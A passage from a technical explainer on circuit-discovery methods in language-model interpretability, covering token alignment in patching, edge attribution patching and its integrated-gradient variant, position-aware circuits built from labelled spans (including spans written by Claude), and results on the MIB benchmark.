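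Even the permitted changes often alter a prompt's token count. The misspellings keep a word's first and last letters and shuffle the rest, so "hands" becomes "hndas". A tokeniser that has one token for "hands" will probably need several for "hndas". Replacing a long word with "the" can reduce the count. The appendix describes replacement as preserving the token count in one place and as changing it in another. The researchers discarded pairs with unequal counts but did not report how many were left.

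The loss must grow with the amount of damage. Suppose that nine changes in ten preserve the token count and that the changes are independent. Ignoring cases in which a gain and a loss cancel out, the share of pairs that survive n changes is

0.9ⁿ

This gives 35% for ten changed words but only 0.5% for fifty. The actual rates are unknown, but any such filter favours short passages and light damage. If one change adds tokens and another removes the same number, the pair passes the filter even though the tokens between the two changes have shifted. The study labels a position as corrupted wherever the tokens differ, so it would also count those shifted words as damaged.

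### Text that cannot be matched

Single-token lists favour common words, because a tokeniser gives whole tokens to strings that were frequent in the text it was trained on. "Mary" and "John" are single tokens in GPT-2, while names such as "Oluwaseun" and "Siobhán" are not. A rule that requires only equal token counts allows longer names, but the researcher must find a suitable partner with the same count, which gets harder as names get longer.

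The restriction is more severe in many other languages. GPT-2's tokeniser builds tokens from bytes, using merges learned from mostly English text. One Tamil or Georgian letter takes three bytes, so a short name can become ten tokens. Newer tokenisers handle more scripts, but the number of tokens per word still varies widely between languages. A researcher who wants single-token names may find hundreds in English and almost none in Tamil. All the text datasets described here are in English.

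Requiring prompts to have the same number of tokens also excludes some of the most natural ways to change a sentence's meaning. Adding "not" reverses a statement but shifts every token after it. Researchers can sometimes avoid the shift by using another word in the same position, as in "the key is not in the box" and "the key is now in the box". But "now" suggests that the key was somewhere else before, so the pair differs in more than negation. Even an imperfect substitute like this is rarely available for removing a step from an argument or adding a distracting sentence. Padding the shorter prompt makes the token counts equal but doesn't put the words in matching positions.

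Paraphrases are even harder to align. "John gave Mary a drink" and "Mary got a drink from John" describe the same event, but the people appear in the opposite order and the second sentence is longer. Haklay and colleagues divided their data in two just to handle a swap of two English names. In Russian or Latin, word endings can show who gave what to whom, so speakers can rearrange the words without changing those roles. A sentence with four freely ordered parts has 24 possible orders, and a researcher aligning a dataset by position would have to choose one of them or treat each separately.

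### The case for a tight frame

Researchers accept these restrictions because a tight template holds everything constant except the variable of interest. Miller and colleagues point out that patching and mean ablation remove only the information that varies between prompts. In the Mary-and-John data, the grammar and the need for a name at the end stay constant, so the experiment isolates how the model chooses between names. If the wording changed too, a drop in the logit difference could come from the names, the grammar or both. Mo and colleagues used a strict filter for a similar reason, to avoid confounds from changes in token length.

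A frame also lets the researcher choose what to trace by choosing which slots to corrupt. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second mention of the subject with the other name, they found only one of the three main Name Mover Heads, which copy the answer to the output, using the logit difference. When they corrupted the first two names, they found all three with nearly every technique they tried. They patched the same heads in both experiments and kept the rest of the sentence identical, so they could attribute the difference to the choice of slot.

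Swapping words within a frame also has the advantage of producing another ordinary sentence. Zhang and Nanda found that on clean prompts, the Name Mover Heads placed 0.58 of their attention on the indirect object. After a name swap, the heads behaved the same way and attended to the new answer. When the researchers instead added random noise to the second mention, the heads divided their attention almost evenly between the indirect object (0.26) and the subject (0.21).

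Zhang and Nanda then restored the S-Inhibition Heads, which normally steer the Name Movers away from the subject. This recovered the full clean logit difference (a score of 1.04) after a name swap, but only 0.49 of it after noise was added. They suggest noise as an alternative when the tokens can't be aligned or no similar word exists. These results are good evidence for preferring a matched swap to noise, but they don't show that a mechanism found in one frame also operates in others.

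Even prompts drawn from the same set of templates can behave quite differently. Miller and colleagues tested the Mary-and-John circuit on individual sentences from 15 templates. The circuit matched the model well on average but not on many of the individual prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

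## Scores added up over all positions

When prompts don't share a template, a researcher can still combine their results by adding up each edge's scores over all positions. This loses the separate results for each position, but it gives every pair of prompts one score per edge, whatever the prompts' length, and these scores can be averaged over the dataset. Automatic methods for finding circuits commonly do this, and they tend to estimate the scores from gradients because actual patching takes too long. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, and patching them one at a time takes one run of the model per edge for every pair of prompts.

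### From a patch to a gradient

Nanda introduced attribution patching in 2023 as a fast approximation to activation patching. It uses the gradient of the metric, which is the rate at which the metric changes as each number in an activation changes. For a small enough change, the new value of the metric is roughly the old value plus the change times the rate:

metric(corrupted activation) ≈ metric(clean activation) + (corrupted − clean) · gradient

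The rest of the model runs on the clean prompt in both cases. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Suppose an activation has two entries, 2 and 1 in the clean run and 0 and 1.5 in the corrupted run. If the gradient is 0.6 for the first entry and −0.2 for the second, the estimated effect of the patch is (−2 × 0.6) + (0.5 × −0.2) = −1.3, so the logit difference should fall by about 1.3.

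One backward pass computes the gradients for all activations, so two forward passes (one per prompt) and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every patch. For patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, Nanda puts the speedup at about 30,000 times. The version above estimates noising, which the later work on edges uses, whereas Nanda's formula estimates denoising because it starts from the corrupted run.

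Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the idea to edges and called the result edge attribution patching (EAP). An edge runs from a source component to a later target. The target's input is the plain sum of the outputs of earlier components, so a small change in one of those outputs changes the input by the same amount. All the edges into a target can therefore share one gradient, the gradient at the target's input. The score for an edge is

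score = Σ [corrupted(t) − clean(t)] · gradient(t), summed over positions t

where corrupted(t) and clean(t) are the source's outputs at position t in the two runs, and gradient(t) belongs to the target's input at the same position. Syed and colleagues average the scores over many pairs, rank the edges by absolute value and keep the top k as the circuit.

As Nanda notes, the estimate is linear, so the attribution for all positions together equals the sum of the attributions for each one. An edge's summed score therefore estimates the effect of patching that edge at every position at once. The effects of real patches don't add up this way when two positions hold copies of the same information.

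The estimates can also be inaccurate. Nanda found them decent for small activations, such as one head's output, but bad for the whole residual stream. Syed and colleagues compared EAP with real patching on a task about Python docstrings in a small model. The scores were weakly correlated (R² of 0.27), and EAP's estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. EAP still recovered the known circuits for the Mary-and-John and Greater-Than tasks better than ACDC, an older method that patches edges one by one.

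Overlap with a known circuit is a weak test, though. Hanna and colleagues found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-built Mary-and-John circuit had a faithfulness of 0%.

### Averaging gradients between the two prompts

A gradient describes the metric only near the point where the researcher computes it. Suppose the metric rises one for one with an activation until the activation reaches 2.5, then stays flat. The activation is 5 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, so patching it lowers the metric by 2.5. But the gradient at the clean value is 0, so EAP gives the activation a score of 0.

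Hanna and colleagues fix this by borrowing integrated gradients, a technique that other researchers had developed for working out which input tokens matter. Their method, EAP-IG, replaces the single gradient with an average over several points between the two prompts:

average gradient = (1/n) Σ gradient at [corrupted + (k/n)(clean − corrupted)], for k = 1 to n

In the toy case with five steps, the activation takes the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The gradients at those values are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4. Multiplying this average by the change of −5 gives −2, which is much closer to the true value of −2.5.

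In the real method, the points are blends of the two prompts' token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. With n = 5, the model runs on inputs that are 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% clean, and each run gives gradients for all the edges, so EAP-IG takes about five times as long as EAP. With n = 1, the two methods are identical.

The blends also allow more metrics, such as KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the clean ones and suits any task. EAP scores every edge at 0 with this metric, because it takes the gradient on the unpatched clean run, where KL divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero.

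Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. The gain from averaging varied a lot:

- On Greater-Than, EAP-IG's circuits were more faithful by about 0.1 at small sizes.
- On naming the country for a capital city, the gap was at least 0.2 at every size.
- On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. EAP had missed the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP, which the other methods scored highly.
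- On the Mary-and-John task, EAP and EAP-IG both levelled off at a faithfulness of 0.6 when scored by logit difference, while circuits from real patching quickly passed 0.8.

Averaging the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts did about as well as EAP-IG on every task except subject-verb agreement, so the intermediate points may matter less than the method's name suggests.

### What still has to line up

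Adding up scores over positions removes the need for alignment across examples, but the two prompts in a pair must still align because the subtraction comes before the sum. In auto_circuit, the library that Miller and colleagues released, the *Edge attribution patching* code replicates Syed and colleagues' method. It stores the activations in arrays with one axis for the prompt, one for the position and one for the entries of the vector. It subtracts the clean array from the corrupted one, multiplies the result by the gradient array entry by entry, and only then adds everything up into one number per edge.

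| Step | Match within a pair | Match across examples |
|---|---|---|
| Blend the embeddings (EAP-IG only) | Same role at each position | Not needed |
| Subtract clean from corrupted activations | Same role at each position | Not needed |
| Multiply by the gradient | Nothing further | Not needed |
| Add up over positions | Nothing further | Not needed |
| Average over pairs | Nothing further | Not needed |

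The function doesn't handle prompts of different lengths, so the subtraction fails on them. Padding the shorter prompt lets the code run, but in the earlier example with "old" inserted before "store", padding at the end leaves every token after "old" misaligned by one position. Padding at the start aligns those tokens but misaligns the ones before "old". Either way, the sum includes some differences between words with different roles, with no sign that anything is wrong.

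EAP-IG relies on matched positions for both its activation differences and its gradients. Halfway between the prompts, position 9 holds a mixture of "John" and "Charlie" in the matched pair, but a mixture of "John" and a comma in the misaligned pair. The misaligned pair's gradients therefore come from an input that makes no sense as a step from one sentence to the other.

When the two prompts in each pair match position by position, summing scores over positions allows different pairs to have different structures. Hanna and colleagues' agreement data has 2,000 sentences with varied structures, and in each pair only the number of the subject changes, as in "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet". A researcher couldn't average the scores at each position across these sentences, but can safely average the summed scores, because they aren't tied to particular positions.

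### When to keep positions

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) keep positions separate if the data comes from a template and matching positions have consistent roles, averaging each position's effects across examples. Otherwise, they add up the effects over positions within each example and then average across examples.

Their circuits consist of features instead of heads and MLPs. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the model's activations, rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and people can often recognise what it responds to. The rule applies to features just as it does to heads or edges.

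Marks and colleagues kept token positions separate for four kinds of subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small language model. One kind puts a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete". The circuit they found has two routes. In one, features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs in general. In the other, features that detect the boundary of the clause help move the subject's number to the end of the clause. Scores summed over positions could pick out the same features, but they can't show that information moved from one place in the sentence to another.

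They summed scores over positions for a classifier that predicts people's professions and for thousands of model behaviours found automatically by clustering. In both cases they had single inputs rather than pairs, so they measured the effect of setting each feature to zero. This also removes the need to align positions within a pair, and it belongs with the methods that use no corrupted run.

The rule allows only two options for a whole dataset. The 15 Mary-and-John templates don't match position by position, so a researcher following the rule would sum scores over all positions, even though five important roles are easy to find in each sentence.

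### Cancellation and overestimation

Haklay and colleagues describe two ways in which adding up positions can distort a ranking of edges. In cancellation, positive and negative scores at different positions offset each other, and the circuit may miss the edge. In overestimation, small scores at many positions add up to more than one large score, so the circuit may include edges that matter little anywhere. Three invented edges illustrate both:

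| Edge | Scores by position | Sum | Sum of absolute values | Largest absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 at one, −5 at another | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| B | +1 at each of fifteen | 15 | 15 | 1 |
| C | +10 at one | 10 | 10 | 10 |

B ranks first by the plain sum, and A looks irrelevant. Ranking by the largest score at any position instead puts C first and B last.

A's score of 0 is correct as an estimate of the effect of patching A at every position at once, because its two effects offset each other. A position-agnostic circuit has to include A everywhere or nowhere, and leaving it out should do little damage while the rest of the model is intact. But both effects are substantial, and someone trying to explain the mechanism would want to find them. The effects may also stop offsetting each other once the researcher ablates other edges. The score doesn't account for this, because EAP scores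 each edge as though the rest of the model were unchanged.

Cancellation is the worse of the two errors for anyone using EAP to draw up a shortlist. Nanda recommends checking the top candidates with real patching, and argues that missing an important component is worse than flagging an unimportant one. This check can catch the error in B's score but not in A's, because cancellation keeps A off the shortlist.

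To see how often this happens, Haklay and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's edges on the Mary-and-John task in three ways. Their reference ranking adds up absolute scores over all positions and examples. To measure cancellation, they compared it with a ranking that adds signed scores over positions, then takes the absolute value of each example's total. To measure overestimation, they compared it with a ranking that uses only the largest absolute score in each example. The table gives the share of top-ranked edges that differ between the rankings. The control is the share that differs when the same method ranks edges on different subsets of the data.

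| Edges compared | Cancellation | Control | Overestimation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

The top 1% of the 32,491 edges is about 325 edges, and each comparison replaces roughly 56 of them. Chance differences between samples would account for about 12 of those replacements. The effect is largest among the top-ranked edges, the ones that go into a small circuit.

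These figures measure how much the rankings disagree. They don't show that the 56 edges are the wrong ones, since neither alternative ranking is known to be correct. They also come from one model and one task with short sentences. Both effects could well be larger on longer prompts, which have more positions over which scores can cancel or accumulate.

Adding up absolute values would prevent cancellation between positions. In the invented example, A's score would rise from 0 to 10. Overestimation would remain, since B would still outrank C, and it can get worse. An edge that alternates between +0.5 and −0.5 over forty positions has a plain sum of 0 but an absolute sum of 20, twice C's score. Small errors in the gradient estimates would add up in the same way. The absolute sum also does not estimate the effect of any actual patch.

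Taking the largest score puts C first, but it undervalues an edge that contributes moderately at many positions. However the researcher ranks the edges, a position-agnostic circuit that includes C must include it at all positions, not only at the one where it matters. Haklay and colleagues developed position-aware EAP in response, which scores and selects edges separately by position.

Scores can also cancel between examples. The auto_circuit code adds signed scores over the whole dataset and ignores the sign only when ranking the edges. An edge that helps in half the prompts and hurts in the other half would therefore score near zero. János Kramár and colleagues had already pointed out this kind of cancellation. Haklay and colleagues' measurement doesn't include it, because they take absolute values before combining examples.

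### Testing a circuit at every position

Ignoring positions also affects how well a circuit seems to work. When Wang and colleagues measured 87% for their Mary-and-John circuit, they ablated even the circuit's own heads at positions where the circuit doesn't use them. Miller and colleagues repeated the test, ablating at every token position instead of only those the circuit specifies, and got consistently lower scores.

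They varied other parts of the test as well:

- Ablating edges instead of whole heads gave substantially higher scores.
- Replacing activations with those from a single three-name sentence gave lower scores than replacing them with an average, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads.
- Working out the percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave much higher scores than averaging the logit differences first.

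A perfect match is 100%, so a lower score can be better than a higher one. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges at the specified positions, the median score was well above 100%, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. This worried them because that version of the test is the closest to what Wang and colleagues proposed.

They advise testing a circuit in the form in which its discoverers specified it. A circuit with listed positions should be tested at those positions, and a circuit of edges should be tested by ablating edges. A circuit built from summed scores lists no positions, so it can only be tested by keeping or ablating each edge at every position in the prompt. If its faithfulness differs from Wang and colleagues' 87%, the difference could come from the circuits, the tests or both.

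### How the MIB benchmark handles positions

MIB, the 2025 benchmark from Mueller and colleagues, compares circuit-finding methods on the same models and data. It fixes the corrupted prompts in advance because they largely determine which task the circuit has to explain. For the Mary-and-John task, the circuit track changes only the second mention of the subject. For example, one prompt has Nick and John at a car dealership and ends just before naming the person Nick offered a nail to. The corrupted version changes the second "Nick" to "Bob". Mueller and colleagues call this the ABC counterfactual, though Wang and colleagues' ABC sentences replace all three names.

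The data comes from 43 templates with 247 places and 319 objects, so a given position has different roles in different prompts. The pairs still meet the requirements for summed scores, because only one name changes within each pair and every name was confirmed to be a single token in all four of the benchmark's language models.

Other tasks are harder to pair. Gemma and Qwen split numbers into single digits, so Mueller and colleagues left those two models out of the benchmark's arithmetic evaluation. ARC, a set of school science questions with four possible answers, has no common token-level template. For ARC, they changed only the format: the order of the answers, the letters that label them, or the type of label. For the simpler multiple-choice task, they also changed what the question was about.

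Replacing one letter with another leaves every token in place as long as both are single tokens. But if the answers are reordered so that a two-word answer swaps places with a five-word one, everything between them shifts even though the total length stays the same. The two prompts pass a length check, but the subtraction still compares tokens with different roles.

Each entry in MIB's circuit track gives every node and edge a score, or a yes or no, which the benchmark applies at all positions in the prompt. Someone with a position-aware circuit would have to remove the position information first, for example by including an edge at every position if the circuit uses it at any. The circuit would then lose the advantage of being smaller. MIB's other track, which is about locating where a model stores a particular variable, requires entrants to specify token positions.

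MIB summarises a method's results over circuits of many sizes in two ways. Both use the curve of faithfulness against circuit size:

- **Circuit performance ratio (CPR)** is the area under the curve. Higher is better, and a value above 1 means that the circuits on average outdo the full model on the metric.
- **Circuit-model distance (CMD)** is the area between the curve and perfect faithfulness. Zero is best.

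Among the methods in the original benchmark paper, EAP-IG with blended embeddings did best on average. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, then reported a competition on the same benchmark, and two of its entries now set the pace. These are the results on the Mary-and-John task:

| Method | CPR, GPT-2 small | CPR, Qwen | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen |
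|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real patching of each edge | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 1.63 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Hybrid-Ens | 2.43 | 1.88 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| ILP + PNR + Bootstrapping | 1.89 | 1.71 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Hybrid-Ens had the strongest CPR results, but its creators entered it for only three combinations of model and task. It averages the scores from EAP, two versions of EAP-IG and a method that learns which edges to prune. ILP + PNR + Bootstrapping covered nine combinations and did especially well on CMD, but it did worse than EAP-IG on multiple-choice questions in Llama, with a CMD of 0.45 against 0.14. The leaderboard remains open to new entries.

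Real patching performed worse than EAP-IG on Qwen, even though EAP-IG only approximates it. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because they had to use fewer examples for real patching. Real patching also tests one edge at a time, and those results may not predict what happens when a researcher removes thousands of edges together.

The second entry uses bootstrapping to address a problem close to cancellation, in which an edge's EAP-IG score is positive in some examples and negative in others. The method repeatedly resamples the training data and discards edges whose sign is unstable. This check comes after the sum over positions, so an edge that scores +6 at one position and −5 at another in every example would pass as a stable +1.

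## Circuits that group positions into labelled spans

Haklay and colleagues developed position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) to avoid the cancellation and overestimation caused by adding up scores over a whole prompt. PEAP scores each edge separately at each position, so positions must again be aligned across examples. To get round this, the researchers divide every prompt into labelled spans, such as the subject or the second action, and average the scores span by span. Earlier automatic methods could in principle keep positions separate, but according to Haklay and colleagues, other researchers had tried them only on templated data or a few examples.

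### Scoring an edge between two positions

EAP only scores edges whose source and target are at the same position. Attention moves information between positions, so a circuit that keeps track of positions also needs edges for attention.

In PEAP's graph, every MLP and attention head has a separate node at each token position. Crossing edges link a head at position t to the same head at each position j that it can read from. Every such pair of positions has three crossing edges, one each for the query, the key and the value. The head's computation is

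s(t, j) = q(t) · k(j) / √d

A(t, j) = exp(s(t, j)) / Σ exp(s(t, i)), summed over positions i = 0 to t

z(t) = W_O Σ A(t, j) v(j), summed over positions j = 0 to t

Here q, k and v are the query, key and value vectors, and d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The first line gives a raw attention score for each pair of positions. The second line applies a softmax, which turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The third line uses those weights to average the value vectors into z(t), which the matrix W_O writes into the residual stream.

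To score a crossing edge, PEAP replaces one vector with its corrupted version, marked with a star, and recomputes the head's output:

| Edge | Replacement | Effect on the head |
|---|---|---|
| Value | v*(j) for v(j) | z*(t) = z(t) + A(t, j) W_O [v*(j) − v(j)] |
| Key | k*(j) for k(j) | s*(t, j) = q(t) · k*(j) / √d, then recompute A and z |
| Query | q*(t) for q(t), only where it meets k(j) | s*(t, j) = q*(t) · k(j) / √d, then recompute A and z |

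The score for the edge is the change in the head's output times the gradient of the metric there:

score = [z*(t) − z(t)] · gradient at z(t)

Suppose the head at the second "John" puts 0.8 of its attention on the first "John" and 0.2 on another token. The value from the first "John" adds 5 to the metric per unit of attention, as measured by the gradient, and the value from the other token adds nothing. If the corrupted value would add 1 per unit, the value edge's score is 0.8 × (1 − 5) = −3.2. If the corrupted key lowers the raw attention score by 1.39, the weight on the first "John" falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and the key edge's score is −0.3 × 5 = −1.5.

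Recomputing the softmax matters most when a head puts nearly all its attention on one token. The weights then barely respond to a small change in the raw score, so a gradient taken through the softmax would be close to zero, even if the corrupted key would shift the head's attention elsewhere. PEAP avoids this error by recomputing the softmax, but it still uses a linear estimate for everything after the head, based on a gradient on the clean prompt, so it can go wrong in the same ways as EAP.

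The query edge also differs from an ordinary patch, which replaces q(t) and so changes the head's raw scores for all the positions it reads from. PEAP changes one of those scores and keeps the clean query for the rest. This shows which pair of positions the query matters for, but the separate effects need not add up to the effect of an ordinary patch. If the corrupted query lowered every raw score by the same amount, an ordinary patch would leave the attention weights unchanged, but PEAP could still attribute large effects to several query edges.

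Separate nodes for each position make the graph much bigger. A prompt of n tokens has n copies of each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, plus three crossing edges in each of the 144 heads for every pair of positions:

edges = 32,491n + 3 · 144 · n(n + 1)/2

For a 12-token Greater-Than prompt, this comes to about 424,000 edges. For Mary-and-John prompts in the ABBA order, Haklay and colleagues report averages of about 593,000 edges in GPT-2 small and 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B.

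They first tried PEAP on Greater-Than, where every prompt has the same layout and scores can be averaged position by position. They used 500 prompts to find circuits and another 500 to test them. The position-aware circuits were about as faithful as position-agnostic ones but had orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of that reduction comes from how edges are counted, because a position-agnostic circuit includes each edge at every position. In a 12-token prompt, that counts as 12 edges even if the edge matters at only one position. The smaller circuit is still easier to interpret, but its size alone doesn't show that PEAP found better components.

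### From tokens to spans

Datasets with more varied sentences need a schema, which is an ordered list of spans that applies to every prompt. Each span is a run of consecutive tokens, every token belongs to exactly one span, and the spans come in the same order in every prompt. For the Mary-and-John sentences, Haklay and colleagues extended the five roles that Wang and colleagues had tracked until they covered the whole sentence:

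| Span | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Prefix | When |
| Indirect object | Mary |
| and | and |
| Subject, first mention | John |
| Token after the first mention | went |
| First action | to the store, |
| Subject, second mention | John |
| Second action | gave a drink |
| to | to |

The schema defines a smaller graph with one position per span. To get the score of an edge in this graph, the method adds up all the token-level scores it covers in each prompt and then averages over the N prompts:

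span score = (1/N) Σ (sum of the token-level scores in prompt i), summed over prompts i = 1 to N

The prompts "The war lasted" and "The Black Plague lasted" can each be divided into three spans called article, subject and verb. We assume that each word is one token. The scores below are invented and are for the value edges of a single head.

| Span-level edge | "The war lasted" | "The Black Plague lasted" | Average |
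|---|---|---|---|
| Article to verb | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Subject to verb | 6 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 5.5 |
| Subject to subject | 1 | 0.5 + 2 + 0.5 = 3 | 2 |

In the second sentence, "Black" contributes 1 to the subject-to-verb edge and "Plague" contributes 4. The subject-to-subject edge there covers three token-level edges: "Black" to itself, "Black" to "Plague", and "Plague" to itself. Averaging by position number would have combined the 6 for "war" to "lasted" with the 2 for "Black" to "Plague", since both run from position 1 to position 2, and given an average of 4 that describes neither edge.

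Spans only align positions across examples. PEAP still takes the starred vectors from the same position numbers in the corrupted prompt, so "The war lasted" needs a corrupted partner with the same layout. The Mary-and-John pairs meet this condition because only the names change. For WinoBias, the dataset about pronouns and professions, Haklay and colleagues used average activations instead of a corrupted partner.

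### Building and testing the circuit

Haklay and colleagues build the circuit backwards from the output, using a slightly modified version of an algorithm by Hanna and colleagues. It starts with only the logits at the last position. At each step, it adds the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into a node already in the circuit, along with the node that edge comes from. After a chosen number of steps, it removes any node with no path back to the embeddings.

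Taking the highest-scoring edges would be easier, but some of them might not connect to the output. When the circuit is built backwards, a strong edge can't be added until the node it leads into is in the circuit, and that node may connect to the output only through a weaker edge.

Testing happens on real prompts, so each span-level edge has to be turned back into token-level edges. If the circuit includes the subject-to-verb edge, the "war" sentence keeps one token-level edge and the "Black Plague" sentence keeps two. The same circuit can therefore have a different size in each prompt, and the published sizes are averages. The researchers ablate every edge outside the circuit and measure two things:

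- Soft faithfulness is the circuit's score on the metric divided by the full model's score.
- Hard faithfulness is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model predict the same next token.

Their main results use hard faithfulness, which is demanding because the circuit's answer must have a higher logit than every other token in the vocabulary, whereas a logit difference compares only two tokens. But a circuit that barely prefers the right token scores the same as one that strongly prefers it.

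### Does adding up favour long spans?

An edge from a span of a tokens to a later span of b tokens adds up a × b scores. Suppose each token of "had too many of them", a five-token span in the WinoBias schema, contributes 0.4 to the last token, while a single-token profession contributes 1.5. The phrase scores 2 and ranks above the profession. If the scores were averaged instead, the phrase would score 0.4 and rank below the profession. Summing may therefore favor longer spans, but Haklay and colleagues didn't compare sums with averages or correct for span length, so we can't tell from their results how large the bias is.

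A good reason to add up an edge's effects across a span is that a span-level circuit keeps or removes the edge for the whole span, and the sum estimates the effect of removing it. Effects spread over many tokens can also be real. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, patching the attention output of layer 18 at any single position had no visible effect, but patching all 34 positions together had a large one. Averaging over positions would have made that layer look unimportant.

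The sum doesn't account for how much a long span adds to the circuit. Keeping the five-token phrase adds five token-level edges, while keeping the profession adds one. Someone looking for the smallest faithful circuit might prefer to rank edges by their score per token-level edge. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) takes a similar approach to a different problem. It calculates how much each token influences each later one, then averages these values for each pair of sentences. This stops a sentence from ranking highly just because it is long, but it also dilutes the effect of one decisive word in a long sentence.

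The scores within a span keep their signs, so positive and negative scores can still cancel, though there is less opportunity for this in a four-token span than in a whole prompt. Spans that are empty in some prompts create the opposite problem to long ones. Haklay and colleagues allow a span to be empty when a prompt has no matching text, for example when "afterwards" is missing, but they still average over all prompts. If a span is empty in half of them, its edges get half the score they would get from averaging only over the prompts where it appears.

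### Letting a language model write the schema

Writing a schema and applying it to hundreds of prompts takes time, so Haklay and colleagues automated both steps with Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave it three groups of five prompts and asked for a schema for each group. They then gave it all 15 prompts and the three draft schemas, and it combined the drafts into a single schema.

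The researchers next had Claude apply the schema to the same 15 prompts, with up to three attempts at each. A program checked every attempt and reported any errors to Claude. If the schema worked on at least 80% of the prompts, the researchers kept it. Otherwise, they restarted the process. They gave Claude no worked examples of schemas, to avoid influencing its choice of spans.

A schema may fit the sentence but not the model under study. One schema in the paper's appendix has a "primary subjects" span. In a sentence about Jason and Crystal, this span contains "Jason and Crystal", and a later span contains the second "Jason". The spans are in order and cover every token, but the circuit can't distinguish attention to Jason from attention to Crystal, which the task depends on.

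In a second version of the pipeline, the researchers therefore also told Claude which tokens had the most influence on the model's output. They measured the influence of the token at position t as

influence(t) = ‖e(t) · gradient at e(t)‖

where e(t) is the token's embedding. A softmax turns these values into shares that add up to 1. In a prompt of n tokens, the mask marks a token if its share is above 1/n, which is the share each would have if all tokens were equally influential.

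Masks for similar sentences can differ. In "Then, Jennifer and John had a long argument, and afterwards Jennifer said to", the mask marks the first comma, all three names, the first "and", and "afterwards". In a shorter variant about Kimberly and Michelle, it marks only the names. Haklay and colleagues therefore instruct Claude to give a marked token its own span only if it is important across many examples. They also tried two ways of measuring influence by patching. These led to very similar schemas but needed a second dataset to supply replacement values, so they chose the gradient.

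Once the schema is final, Claude applies it to each prompt in the dataset separately. The result is valid if it contains all the spans in the right order and assigns every token to exactly one span. A program can check this, and the researchers dropped the prompts that failed. Correctness is the share of spans that match those a person assigned using the same schema. Valid prompts with incorrect spans stayed in the data because finding these mistakes automatically isn't generally feasible.

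A run counted as successful if at least 90% of the prompts were valid. These are the results for the datasets in the main comparison:

| Model and dataset | Valid, no mask | Valid, with mask | Correct, no mask | Correct, with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Mary-and-John | 92.4% | 98.7% | 88.3% | 86.8% |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, Mary-and-John | 99.9% | 96.1% | 96.0% | 96.3% |
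| Llama-3-8B, WinoBias | 98.5% | 96.5% | 89.0% | 98.6% |

The table makes the pipeline look more reliable than it was, since Haklay and colleagues ran it three times for each setting and selected runs by validity. Counting the other versions of the datasets, 28 of the 42 runs in their appendix reached 90%, and the worst reached 48.1%. Every setting had at least one successful run. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o didn't meet the thresholds when tried in place of Claude. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes in applying a schema, but correctness only measures whether Claude applied the schema as a person would, not whether the schema was good.

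### How faithful the circuits are

Haklay and colleagues judged the schemas by the resulting circuits. For each task, they plotted hard faithfulness against circuit size for four kinds of circuit: position-agnostic, and position-aware with a schema written by a person, by Claude alone, or by Claude with the mask. On every task, the position-aware circuits reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes than the position-agnostic ones.

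The differences between schemas were smaller and less consistent, and are easiest to explain for Greater-Than. The person's schema and Claude's schema with the mask both separated the first two digits of the starting year from the last two, and their circuits did not differ significantly in faithfulness. Without the mask, Claude put all four digits in one span, and the small circuits were less faithful. The task depends on the last two digits, but a circuit with this schema has to include edges for the century as well. The disadvantage disappeared in larger circuits.

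For the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, the automated circuits closely matched those from the human schema. In Llama-3-8B, the main text describes Claude's schemas as slightly better than the human one and suggests that a schema designed around GPT-2 small may not fit Llama. The appendix, which has the results of all three runs, reports no significant difference between the three schemas. The evidence that Llama needs a different schema is therefore weak, although different models could plausibly divide up a sentence differently.

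The main text also reports a significant improvement from the mask. In the appendix, the gap between the schemas in GPT-2 small is smaller in some runs and when measured by soft faithfulness. The mask clearly helped Claude split the year in Greater-Than and consistently improved the main results on WinoBias, but its benefit on the Mary-and-John task is uncertain.

For WinoBias, Haklay and colleagues kept only prompts on which Llama gave the stereotyped wrong answer, so a faithful circuit should give that answer too. Unexpectedly, soft faithfulness first dropped sharply as they added edges, and around the drop the circuits often gave the correct answer instead. Larger circuits went back to the stereotyped answer. The drop was deeper for circuits that kept positions separate. The researchers suggest that some components push towards both answers at once, but they did not examine the components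 to check this.

### Order and choice of spans

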